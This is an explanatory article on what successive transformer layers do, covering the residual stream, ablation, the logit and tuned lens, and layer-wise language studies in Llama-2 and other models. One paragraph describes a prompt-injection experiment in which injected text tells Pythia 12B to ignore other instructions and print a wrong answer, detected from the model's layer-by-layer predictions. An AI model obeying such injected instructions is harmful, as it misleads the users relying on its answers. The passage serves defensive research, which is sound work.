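# What successive layers do in language models: intermediate readouts, layer removal and self-repair

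## How layers build up a prediction, and how their roles are tested

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. The layers share one layout but have separate learned weights, and each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers; GPT-3 has 96. Researchers have long asked whether the early, middle and late layers have distinct jobs and how many layers a model needs, and their findings depend a good deal on how they test these questions.

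### From a token to a probability

Northeastern's *Week 1*, a university course page on inspecting language models, gives the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The model predicts the next word, "trumpet", at the last position, where the token is "the".

The model first looks up "the" in a learned table to get its embedding, a vector (list of numbers). At this point the vector encodes the word "the" and nothing about jazz. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a Llama-style model with 32 layers, in which this vector has 4,096 numbers.

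The first layer then acts in two steps. Its attention sublayer computes how much weight this position should give to itself and to each earlier position, then fetches a weighted mix of information from them. Information about Miles Davis can reach the position of "the" only through attention. The MLP sublayer (a small network called a multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each sublayer outputs a vector of the same length as its input, and the model adds this output to the running vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing itself.

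Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the step at layer $l$ in a form equivalent to this:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream on arrival at layer $l$, and $a_l + m_l$ is the layer's contribution. Counting starts at zero, so $h_0$ is the embedding. (Some models, the Pythia family among them, run the two sublayers in parallel, and their MLP reads $h_l$ without $a_l$.)

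Norm rescales the stream to a standard size before a sublayer reads it. Many models use a version named RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

For $z = (3, 4)$ the divisor is about 3.54, and the result without the learned constants $G$ is (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) gives the same result. A sublayer therefore receives the stream's direction but not its length. A contribution of a given length changes the direction of a long stream less than that of a short one.

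After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Together, these two operations are called the unembedding. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results to give probabilities. If "trumpet", "piano" and "guitar" made up the whole vocabulary and had logits of 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

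### The unrolled sum

Applying the update rule again and again, from the last layer back to the embedding, gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The final stream is the embedding plus everything the layers added to it. An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) splits the sum further by giving each head its own term. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by reading a piece of information and writing its negative.

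The sum makes midway readouts possible. The stream has the same length at every depth, so the unembedding can be applied to $h_5$ as well as to $h_L$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that decoding $h_5$ amounts to setting all the remaining contributions to zero. The sum also makes it possible to remove a layer. If layer 5 adds nothing, layer 6 still receives a vector of the right length that contains the embedding and the first five contributions. In a network that replaces its vector at every step, the next layer would receive an input from the wrong stage of processing.

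In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues held the divisor in the final normalisation fixed at its value in the intact run. With the divisor fixed, each term of the sum adds its own share to a token's logit. In a made-up model with three layers, the embedding might add 0.5 to the logit of "trumpet", the first layer 1.0, the second 2.0 and the third −0.5, for a total of 3.0. A readout with the same divisor would give 1.5 after the first layer and 3.5 after the second.

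If we remove the second layer, subtraction predicts a logit of 1.0. But the third layer now reads a different stream, so its output changes too. It might write +0.7 instead of −0.5, which would make the logit 2.2. Removing the second layer would then lower the logit by only 0.8 (its total effect), even though that layer contributed 2.0 directly (its direct effect).

The sum describes a completed run exactly, but it is a poor guide to what happens after a change. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on transformer architecture, makes the general argument that altering the stream at one layer changes every later contribution non-linearly, through the MLPs, the normalisation and the attention to other positions. The note adds that one could write even a network without residual connections as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the latest output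 and zero on the rest. On this view, the additive form makes it possible to compute a readout partway through the model but does not make that readout valid. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a readout reflects anything the model is about to output, and how much damage removing a layer does.

### Ways of switching a component off

Ablating a component, which may be a whole layer, a sublayer or a single head, means replacing its output during a run. Li and Janson (2024) formally define the three common replacements in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. In the three-layer example, suppose the second layer contributes 2.0 to the "trumpet" logit on the Miles Davis prompt, 0.6 on average over a large set of prompts, and −0.3 on a prompt about Marie Curie.

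| Ablation | What replaces the output | Share of the "trumpet" logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2.0 |
| Zero | a vector of zeros | 0 |
| Mean | the average output over many prompts | 0.6 |
| Resample | the output on another prompt | −0.3 |

Layer skipping leaves the stream unchanged at a layer, so $h_{l+1} = h_l$. This is the same as zero-ablating the entire layer.

The choice of replacement matters because a new value deletes what the component had computed about the prompt and can also insert something false, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The Marie Curie output may lead later layers to process the prompt as if it were partly about chemistry, and a vector of zeros may produce a stream unlike any that occurred in training. Belrose and colleagues describe a misleading case in which a direction in the stream has a large value on every input, so that it carries no information about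 the prompt, but the rest of the network depends on that value as a constant. Setting it to zero would do great harm and make the direction look important, even though replacing it with its average would do almost no harm.

Li and Janson estimated how much of the damage from ablation comes from spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For every attention head and MLP sublayer, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. Such a constant contains no information about the prompt, so any further damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. These figures come from single components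 on one task in a small model, and may well differ for whole layers.

Other work also finds zero ablation to be the most disruptive option. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut models down to the components that a task needs, and had to keep more of them to preserve performance when it used zero ablation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zero ablation changes the length of the residual stream the most. Ablating one head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%, and the final normalisation then divides what remains by a smaller number. Skipping a whole layer amounts to setting its output to zero, so some of the damage recorded in layer-skipping studies may not come from losing what the layer computed.

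### Comparing two runs

Researchers need a number for how far an altered model's prediction lies from the original one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an intact model with probabilities $p$ and an altered one with probabilities $q$,

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the altered model gives less probability to tokens that the intact model favours. In the three-word vocabulary above, lowering the "trumpet" logit from 3.0 to 2.2 reduces its probability from 0.84 to 0.71, which gives a divergence of about 0.05 (with natural logarithms). If the third layer had not responded, the logit would have been 1.0 and the divergence about 0.38. The same measure is used for readouts, to compare a midway prediction with the final one.

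Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and ranges from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (same direction). If the stream is (3, 4), a contribution of (6, 8) scores 1, (4, −3) scores 0 and (−3, −4) scores −1. Csordás and colleagues interpret a positive similarity between a contribution and the stream as strengthening what is already there, a negative one as erasing it, and zero as writing something new. They warn that the measure can mislead when a layer does several of these at once. For example, if the stream is (10, 0), a contribution of (−1, 5) scores about −0.2, which suggests mild erasure even though most of what the layer wrote was new.

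### Stages or a running guess

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that a language model's layers form four stages, each a group of neighbouring layers with its own role: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, so stages can overlap, and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

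The other account, iterative inference, holds that each layer makes a small improvement to a running guess. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea an exact form for ResNets, image classifiers whose blocks also add their output $F(h)$ to a running representation. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, that results from feeding $h$ straight into the final classifier. If the blocks' outputs are small, then approximately

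$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. A block whose output points even slightly the other way makes its term negative and lowers the loss, so training encourages every block to do this. In the ResNets tested, the cosine similarity between output and gradient was negative for all blocks, most clearly for the higher ones.

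Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's contribution and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, which is small but far more than chance would give in a space of over eight million dimensions. So layers improve the guess, but more than 99% of each contribution's squared length lies at right angles to the gradient, which leaves room to write other things, such as material that only a later layer will use.

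The accounts imply different effects from removing a layer. If every layer refines the prediction by one small step, removing any one of them should do little damage, because the next layer receives a slightly worse guess in a form it can already handle. If layers have distinct jobs, the damage should vary with depth and be severe wherever other layers depend on something that only the removed layer does. But a stage of ten similar layers could also lose one with little damage. Minor damage from removing a middle layer is therefore consistent with both accounts, and sharp differences between depths are better evidence for stages.

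The two accounts can apply to different layers of the same network. Jastrzębski and colleagues removed single blocks from four ResNet designs. In two of these, the first few blocks changed the representation heavily (by up to twice its original length), and accuracy collapsed when one of them was removed, whereas removing a higher block usually made little difference. The other two designs had extra convolution layers between groups of blocks, and no single removal did as much harm. The researchers concluded that lower blocks tend to build new representations and higher ones to refine them. The formula above assumes small contributions, so it is least reliable for the lower blocks.

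The available tests on language models address different parts of this dispute. A readout shows what can be decoded from the residual stream at a given depth, but according to Northeastern's course page, it is not causal evidence that the model uses that information. Removing a layer shows how much the output depends on it after the remaining layers have responded. To find out which layers respond, McGrath and colleagues recorded each sublayer's contribution to the top token's logit in an intact run. They then replaced one sublayer's output with its output on another prompt and recorded the contributions again, using 15 alternative prompts to reduce noise. Ablating a sublayer cannot affect earlier ones, so any change in a later sublayer's contribution is a response to the ablation.

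## The logit lens: decoding a prediction from an intermediate layer

The simplest way to get a prediction out of the middle of the stack is to treat the residual stream there as if it had already passed the last layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. It takes the stream $h_l$, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$, and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

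$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The method needs no training. $W_U$ holds one vector for each vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the normalised residual stream.

Take a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words, whose vectors in $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "trumpet", (0, 2) for "piano" and (−1, 1) for "guitar". Suppose the stream reaches layer 5 as (3, 4) and layer 5 adds (5, 2), so that layer 6 receives (8, 6). With RMSNorm and learned constants of 1, the readouts are:

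| | $h_5$ = (3, 4) | $h_6$ = (8, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised stream | (0.85, 1.13) | (1.13, 0.85) |
| "trumpet": logit (probability) | 1.70 (0.33) | 2.26 (0.61) |
| "piano": logit (probability) | 2.26 (0.59) | 1.70 (0.34) |
| "guitar": logit (probability) | 0.28 (0.08) | −0.28 (0.05) |

The top token changes from "piano" to "trumpet". The contribution (5, 2) points partly towards "piano", but the logit of "piano" falls. The stream has doubled in length, so the normalisation divides it by twice as much.

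### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The original post mainly used the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its main test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, often of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "GPT-3, an", the early readouts included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", the start of "an autoregressive", an early readout completed the word as "autoreceptor", which later layers corrected. The readouts converged on the model's own final answer even when it was wrong. After "model with 175", the readout started at "million" and ended at a comma, although the text has "billion".

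To measure this convergence, nostalgebraist took the token the model ultimately ranked first and checked its rank at every earlier layer. By the middle of the network, that token was usually already among the top candidates. The KL divergence between each layer's readout and the final output dropped steeply after the first layer, then declined more smoothly.

The early readouts almost never resembled the input. In GPT-2, the current word disappeared from the top of the readout after a single layer, rather than gradually over the middle layers. According to the post, this suggests that the model immediately converts its input into a guess about the next token and then refines that guess, which is an informal version of the iterative-inference account.

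The post points out that the lens would produce gibberish on a network that computed exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotated its vectors at every layer, so it is not obvious that the lens should work on GPT-2. The post gives two reasons to expect GPT-2's layers to share coordinates, though neither guarantees it. Each layer adds to the stream, so the coordinates stay the same unless something pushes them to change. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which penalizes many small changes less than one large one: the square of a single weight of 4 is 16, while the squares of four weights of 1 add up to 4.

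One prompt made the sudden loss of the input harder to explain. The prompt contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the readout at that position ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model had evidently kept the word somewhere, in a form the lens did not decode.

Readers' comments led to an addendum. KL divergence changes when the two distributions are swapped, so the apparent leap away from the input came partly from measuring everything from the output's side. Measured from the input's side, the jump was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the first "plasma" stayed strikingly high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them, but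 admitted that "G" and "PT" faded quickly even though they were also new to the passage. Another commenter found the jump unsurprising because the embedding can only support a guess based on one word, and the first layer is the first to use the rest of the text. A reader also commented that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before.

### Where the readout breaks down

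In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI. The plain lens extracted little from GPT-Neo. A modified version runs the stream through the model's last layer before decoding it:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_l) = \text{Norm}\big(h_l + F_L(h_l)\big)\,W_U$$

Here $F_L$ is the last layer's contribution, computed from the intermediate stream. Belrose and colleagues found that this helped only partly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B they saw no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

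They had similar trouble with BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and with OPT-125M, a small one from Meta. In both, the top token was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. The lens had shown the reverse in GPT-2, so the claim that a transformer drops its input at once does not hold for transformers in general. Given the addendum, it may not be quite right even for GPT-2.

The lens can also be biased even where its output looks sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the readout and once for the final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the same measure between the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits. The lens thus gave some tokens far too much probability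 at most layers, whatever the text was about.

One problem is that the later layers' contributions need not average zero. If they always add some constant vector, the unembedding is adapted to streams that include it, but the lens applies the unembedding to a stream without it. The other problem is that layers may use different coordinates. In the worked example, suppose the early layers had stored the two numbers in the opposite order, so that the stream reached layer 5 as (4, 3), and layer 5 corrected for this and still passed on (8, 6). The model's output would be the same, but the lens at layer 5 would now give "trumpet" a probability of 0.61 instead of 0.33, and its readouts would no longer show the prediction changing between the two layers.

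Real models show a gradual version of this. Belrose and colleagues compared how the stream's coordinates vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns differed more between layers that were farther apart. The pattern often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the lens assumes. To compensate, they trained a correction for each layer, which they called the tuned lens.

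Researchers still use the untrained logit lens, but they choose more carefully which layers to apply it to. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, applies it only to the last ten layers, on the grounds that early readouts can be poorly calibrated.

### Decodable, believed, used

Descriptions of lens results often conflate three claims: that a token can be decoded at layer $l$, that the model "believes" it there, and that later layers use it.

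Whether a token is decodable depends only on the vector $h_l$ and the matrix $W_U$, so we can calculate it. When BLOOM's readout ranks the input token highest, that token is decodable, but we can't yet conclude anything from this about what BLOOM is doing.

The original post described the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step. For that to hold, the readout would have to be something like the model's current estimate of the next token, and the bias measured on GPT-Neo counts against it. Belrose and colleagues make the point with an argument about betting. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance, because the observer could then bet against them and expect to win. If the readout at layer 10 gives some word too much probability on average, anyone who knows this can predict that later layers will lower it. A sequence of such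 readouts is therefore a poor model of beliefs changing in response to evidence. (One could reply that a network's intermediate states need not be rational to count as beliefs, but then it is unclear what calling them beliefs adds to calling them decodable.)

No readout can show whether later layers *use* the decoded token, because that is a causal claim. If they do use it, changing the part of the stream behind the readout should change what those layers do. The "plasma" prompt shows that information can be in use without being decodable at the position where the model needs it. Decodable information can also go unused, since later layers read the stream through their own weights, which may ignore the directions that $W_U$ picks out.

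Testing whether the model uses the information in the stream requires an intervention. A common one, activation patching, copies the stream at one layer from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then runs the remaining layers. This amounts to resample ablation applied to the stream itself, with a carefully chosen second prompt. The best-known claim about middle layers from the logit lens shows why it is important to distinguish the three readings.

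### English words in the middle of Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained mostly on English processes other languages by way of English. They studied Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. The models' training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

Many tokens belong to more than one language, so the researchers needed words whose language was unambiguous. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. The model had to translate a word into Chinese after four examples, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. At every layer, the researchers applied the lens at the last position and recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese token and its English counterpart. They ran the same tests with 104 German,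 56 French and 115 Russian words.

On translation and gap-filling, neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese one overtook it only near the end. With a prompt that asks for the Chinese for French "fleur", intermediate layers decode to "flower". For translation into Chinese in the 80-layer model, the researchers distinguished three phases:

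| Layers | Entropy of the readout | Token energy | Leading language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rising to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. A uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, so the readout from the first 40 layers is close to uniform.

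In the repetition task, where the model only had to copy a word, English still usually came first for German, French and Russian, though less markedly. For Chinese, the probabilities of the English and Chinese words rose together. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer caused this difference. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones.

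It would be natural to conclude that Llama-2 translates into English, works there, and translates back. The researchers themselves did not, and their reason was the token energy. This compares how closely the stream $h$ lines up with the vocabulary's vectors $u_t$ and how closely those vectors line up with each other. With $v$ tokens in the vocabulary,

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

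The percentages in the table are root-mean-square averages of $E(h)$. A low value means that most of the stream lies in directions that hardly affect the logits, so the lens decodes only a small part of it. The rest can hold context, the requested language, or information for later layers. Wendler and colleagues therefore proposed that the middle layers work with concepts, and that the vectors for concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model's training data contained much more English.

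A made-up example shows how the logit lens could read out an English word without any processing in English. The stream has two numbers, the first representing the concept of a flower and the second representing Chinese. The English word for flower has the vector (2, −1), and the Chinese word has (1, 1). A stream of (1, 0) contains the concept and nothing about language, yet it gives the English word a logit of 2 and the Chinese word a logit of 1. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the logits become 0 and 3, so the Chinese word now ranks first, although neither step involved translation.

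### Does an English readout mean English processing?

Clément Dumas and the four researchers from the Llama-2 work then tested this by patching, in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). They ran the 32-layer Llama-2 on two prompts, one asking it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. Patching at any layer up to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Patching at layers 12 to 16 changed it to "lemon" in Italian, and patching from about layer 17 on changed it to "book" in Italian.

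So from about layer 12, the residual stream encodes the requested language in a form that later layers use. Yet in the same model, the logit lens favors English for most of the second half of the network and the target language only near the end. This is hard to reconcile with the model literally forming its answer in English and then translating it, but it fits the idea that the model uses concepts whose representations lie near English words.

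A second experiment tested whether the concept is tied to a language. Dumas and colleagues averaged the stream for the same word over prompts in five input languages and patched the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the model should struggle to use the average. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose in Llama-2 and several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23, a model trained to be multilingual. The result supports shared concepts but does not show whether they lie closer to English, since an average over languages could be usable either way. The words were also simple and easy to translate, and the researchers note that parallel work on factual recall found the concept and the language entering in the opposite order.

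A separate dispute is whether the lean toward English comes from the model or from the lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a statistical model to the same hidden states. The statistical model fits one cluster of states per language and estimates which cluster a new state belongs to. On exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more weight to English than the other two methods did. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1.

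The other two methods also have biases. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final output, which is in the target language, so it may remove English from the intermediate readout, which is why Wendler and colleagues did not use it. The clusters come from states recorded on text in each language, which favours the language of the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues say that they cannot tell which method, if any, reflects the internal computation. But their results do not show that the English readout is merely an artefact. On translation prompts that involved no English, the logit lens readout showed English strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three, and a fault in the lens alone would not obviously produce that order.

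*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports from logit-lens readouts that Qwen-3 shifts towards English tokens at an earlier layer than two other reasoning models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, and calls this evidence suggestive rather than causal. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the lens to track the rank of the correct answer to maths problems posed in different languages, and argues for a reasoning pathway centred on English. The answers are mostly numbers, though, so the rank curves show when an answer becomes decodable but give little indication of the language the model used to reach it.

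The most detailed causal evidence so far comes from Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. For sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, they copied the last position's stream from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they used the stream from a different sentence and an average over many sentences. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patches from runs that translated into English had almost no effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, the output switched to English with every type of patch. Its score against the English reference translation rose from 8.0 to 28.5 with a patch from the same sentence and from 7.8 to 28.5 with one from a different sentence. The choice of sentence began to matter only at layer 17. When the patch came from a run that translated into a language other than English, the switch happened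 much less often, and mostly around layers 22 to 24. In Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the language also switched before the choice of sentence mattered, but at different depths. A logit-lens check on Gemma broadly agreed with the patching results.

Qian and Scherrer interpret this as the middle layers defaulting to English before the content appears. However, the patches came from prompts that asked for English, so an early switch to English may be an effect of that request. The evidence for a default is that other languages switch later, but the Italian result in Llama-2 suggests that early switching may not be unique to English.

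Their study also found a clear case of information that was present but not used where it was found. At layers 24 and 25 of Gemma, 50 directions from a learned dictionary accounted for over 90% of the difference between a request for Norwegian Nynorsk and one for Swedish. Yet replacing the whole stream at the last position at these layers changed the output language in only 6–7% of cases, compared with 0–3% with no patch. The researchers suggest that the signal may act through other positions, or that changing it would take interventions at several layers at once.

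## The tuned lens and other trained readouts

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both faults of the logit lens. It learns a small map for each layer that adjusts for the mismatch in coordinates and for what later layers add on average. With this map, early readouts predict the model's output much better, though the map may be doing some of the predicting itself.

### One map per layer

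Belrose and colleagues first added a learned constant vector $b_l$ to the residual stream, to stand in for what the later layers add regardless of the input.

A constant cannot correct for representational drift, the gradual change in coordinates from layer to layer. Some of the mismatch comes from a few coordinates with enormous variance. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of these, and they dominate any comparison between layers. Removing them did not eliminate the drift.

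A matrix can undo a change of coordinates. If a layer stores two numbers in the opposite order, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) turns (4, 3) back into (3, 4). The tuned lens therefore has a matrix $A_l$ as well as a constant:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l) = \text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W_U$$

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant. Belrose and colleagues call each layer's matrix and constant, $(A_l, b_l)$, a translator. Training starts with $A_l$ as the identity matrix and $b_l$ as zero, which gives exactly the logit lens.

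The language model itself stays frozen. The researchers run it on ordinary text, record the stream $h_l$ and the model's final distribution $p$ at every position, and adjust only the translator to minimise the average KL divergence:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big)\big]$$

Training a tuned lens takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. A full set of translators took under an hour to train on eight GPUs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) still uses the same number of steps and tokens to train its lenses, and checks that an untrained translator reproduces the logit lens.

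The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, even when that output is wrong. After "model with 175", for example, GPT-2 predicted a comma where the text had "billion". A probe (a small classifier that takes a network's internal vectors as input) trained on the correct next word would lower its loss by extracting "billion" from the residual stream, even if GPT-2's remaining layers never did so. Belrose and colleagues chose the model's output as the target so that training would not reward the lens for learning more than the model had. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does use the truth as a target, on artificial sequences whose real next-token probabilities can be calculated. It warns that the trained map may then reveal mechanisms the model does not use, and it adds shuffled and random targets as controls.

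Learning a map within the stream also takes fewer parameters than learning a new unembedding for every layer. With a stream of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000, the map's matrix has about 17 million entries, against 205 million for a new unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings needed more training and often ended up with worse predictions. The maps' parameters still add up when researchers read sublayers as well as layers. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that full matrices for about six reading points per layer would have nearly half as many parameters as the model itself. Some newer lenses use low-rank matrices, which need far fewer parameters.

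### Better predictions, less bias

Belrose and colleagues trained lenses for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. They compared the readouts by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a uniform choice among eight tokens.

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across these model families, and its results varied less across Pythia models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave interpretable predictions at depths where the logit lens gave none. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens was better whether or not the readout included the model's last layer.

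The tuned lens was also much less biased towards particular tokens. Training directly reduces this bias, because if a readout gives a token too much probability on average, shifting the constant term away from that token lowers the loss. Low average bias is therefore weak evidence that the readout is right on any particular prompt.

To see how far neighbouring layers share coordinates, the researchers applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to another. The rise in loss, which they call the transfer penalty, was small for nearby layers and larger where the layers' covariance patterns differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and covariance similarity. The penalty also depended on direction. Transferring a translator from a layer with the two high-variance coordinates to an earlier layer without them raised the loss more than transferring one the other way.

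Translators also remained usable after the model was fine-tuned. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the transferred lens's divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On a set of chat conversations, their divergence did not differ significantly.

### Prediction trajectories

A lens gives a distribution at each layer, and Belrose and colleagues call the sequence of these distributions the prediction trajectory. In the models they tested, it tended to converge smoothly to the final output, with lower perplexity at each successive layer.

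The prediction depth of a trajectory is the layer after which the top token no longer changes. If "trumpet" leads from layer 20 onwards, the prediction depth is 20. The researchers compared this depth with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to the same question had settled. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven reported tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66, so predictions for questions that took longer to learn also tended to settle in later layers. With the logit lens, two of the correlations were negative.

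They also used trajectories to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input. Their attack told Pythia 12B to ignore other instructions and print a wrong answer. They fitted a standard outlier detector to trajectories from normal prompts and tested how well it separated attacked prompts from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 1.00 on five of nine tasks and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. But a baseline that used only the middle layer's stream did at least as well on eight of the nine. The attack does change the trajectory, then, but the middle layer alone may be enough to detect it.

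### Does the map do the model's work?

The main objection to trained readouts is that the learned map may perform a step that the model has not yet performed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that learned maps may obscure intermediate steps and produce something that resembles the final output.

One reply is that an affine map can compute very little. It cannot bring in information from other positions, and it cannot detect that exactly one of two features is present, because that requires combining them non-linearly. So the information a tuned lens reads out must already be in the residual stream at that position.

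But some of a model's steps may themselves be nearly linear. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hernandez and colleagues that approximated the step from a musician to an instrument with a linear map. Given the model's representation of Miles Davis, the map produces "trumpet".

Suppose, then, that the stream has two numbers. At layer 5 it is (1, 0) if the prompt is about Miles Davis and (−1, 0) if it is about the pianist Thelonious Monk. Later layers look up the instrument and add (0, 3) for Davis or (0, −3) for Monk. The unembedding vectors are (0, 1) for "trumpet" and (0, −1) for "piano". Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens at layer 5 gives both words a logit of 0, which is correct in the sense that the model has not looked up an instrument yet. A tuned lens trained on many such prompts can learn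 a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), which turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), so "trumpet" gets a logit of 3. The lens has done the lookup. (Real translators train on general text, so they can only learn links that recur often enough to lower the loss.)

Belrose and colleagues also offer a causal test. They first searched for the directions in the stream that matter most to the lens. To erase a direction $v$, they mean-ablated the stream's component along it, an operation written $r(h, v)$ below. They defined the direction's influence on a function $f$, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, as

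$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

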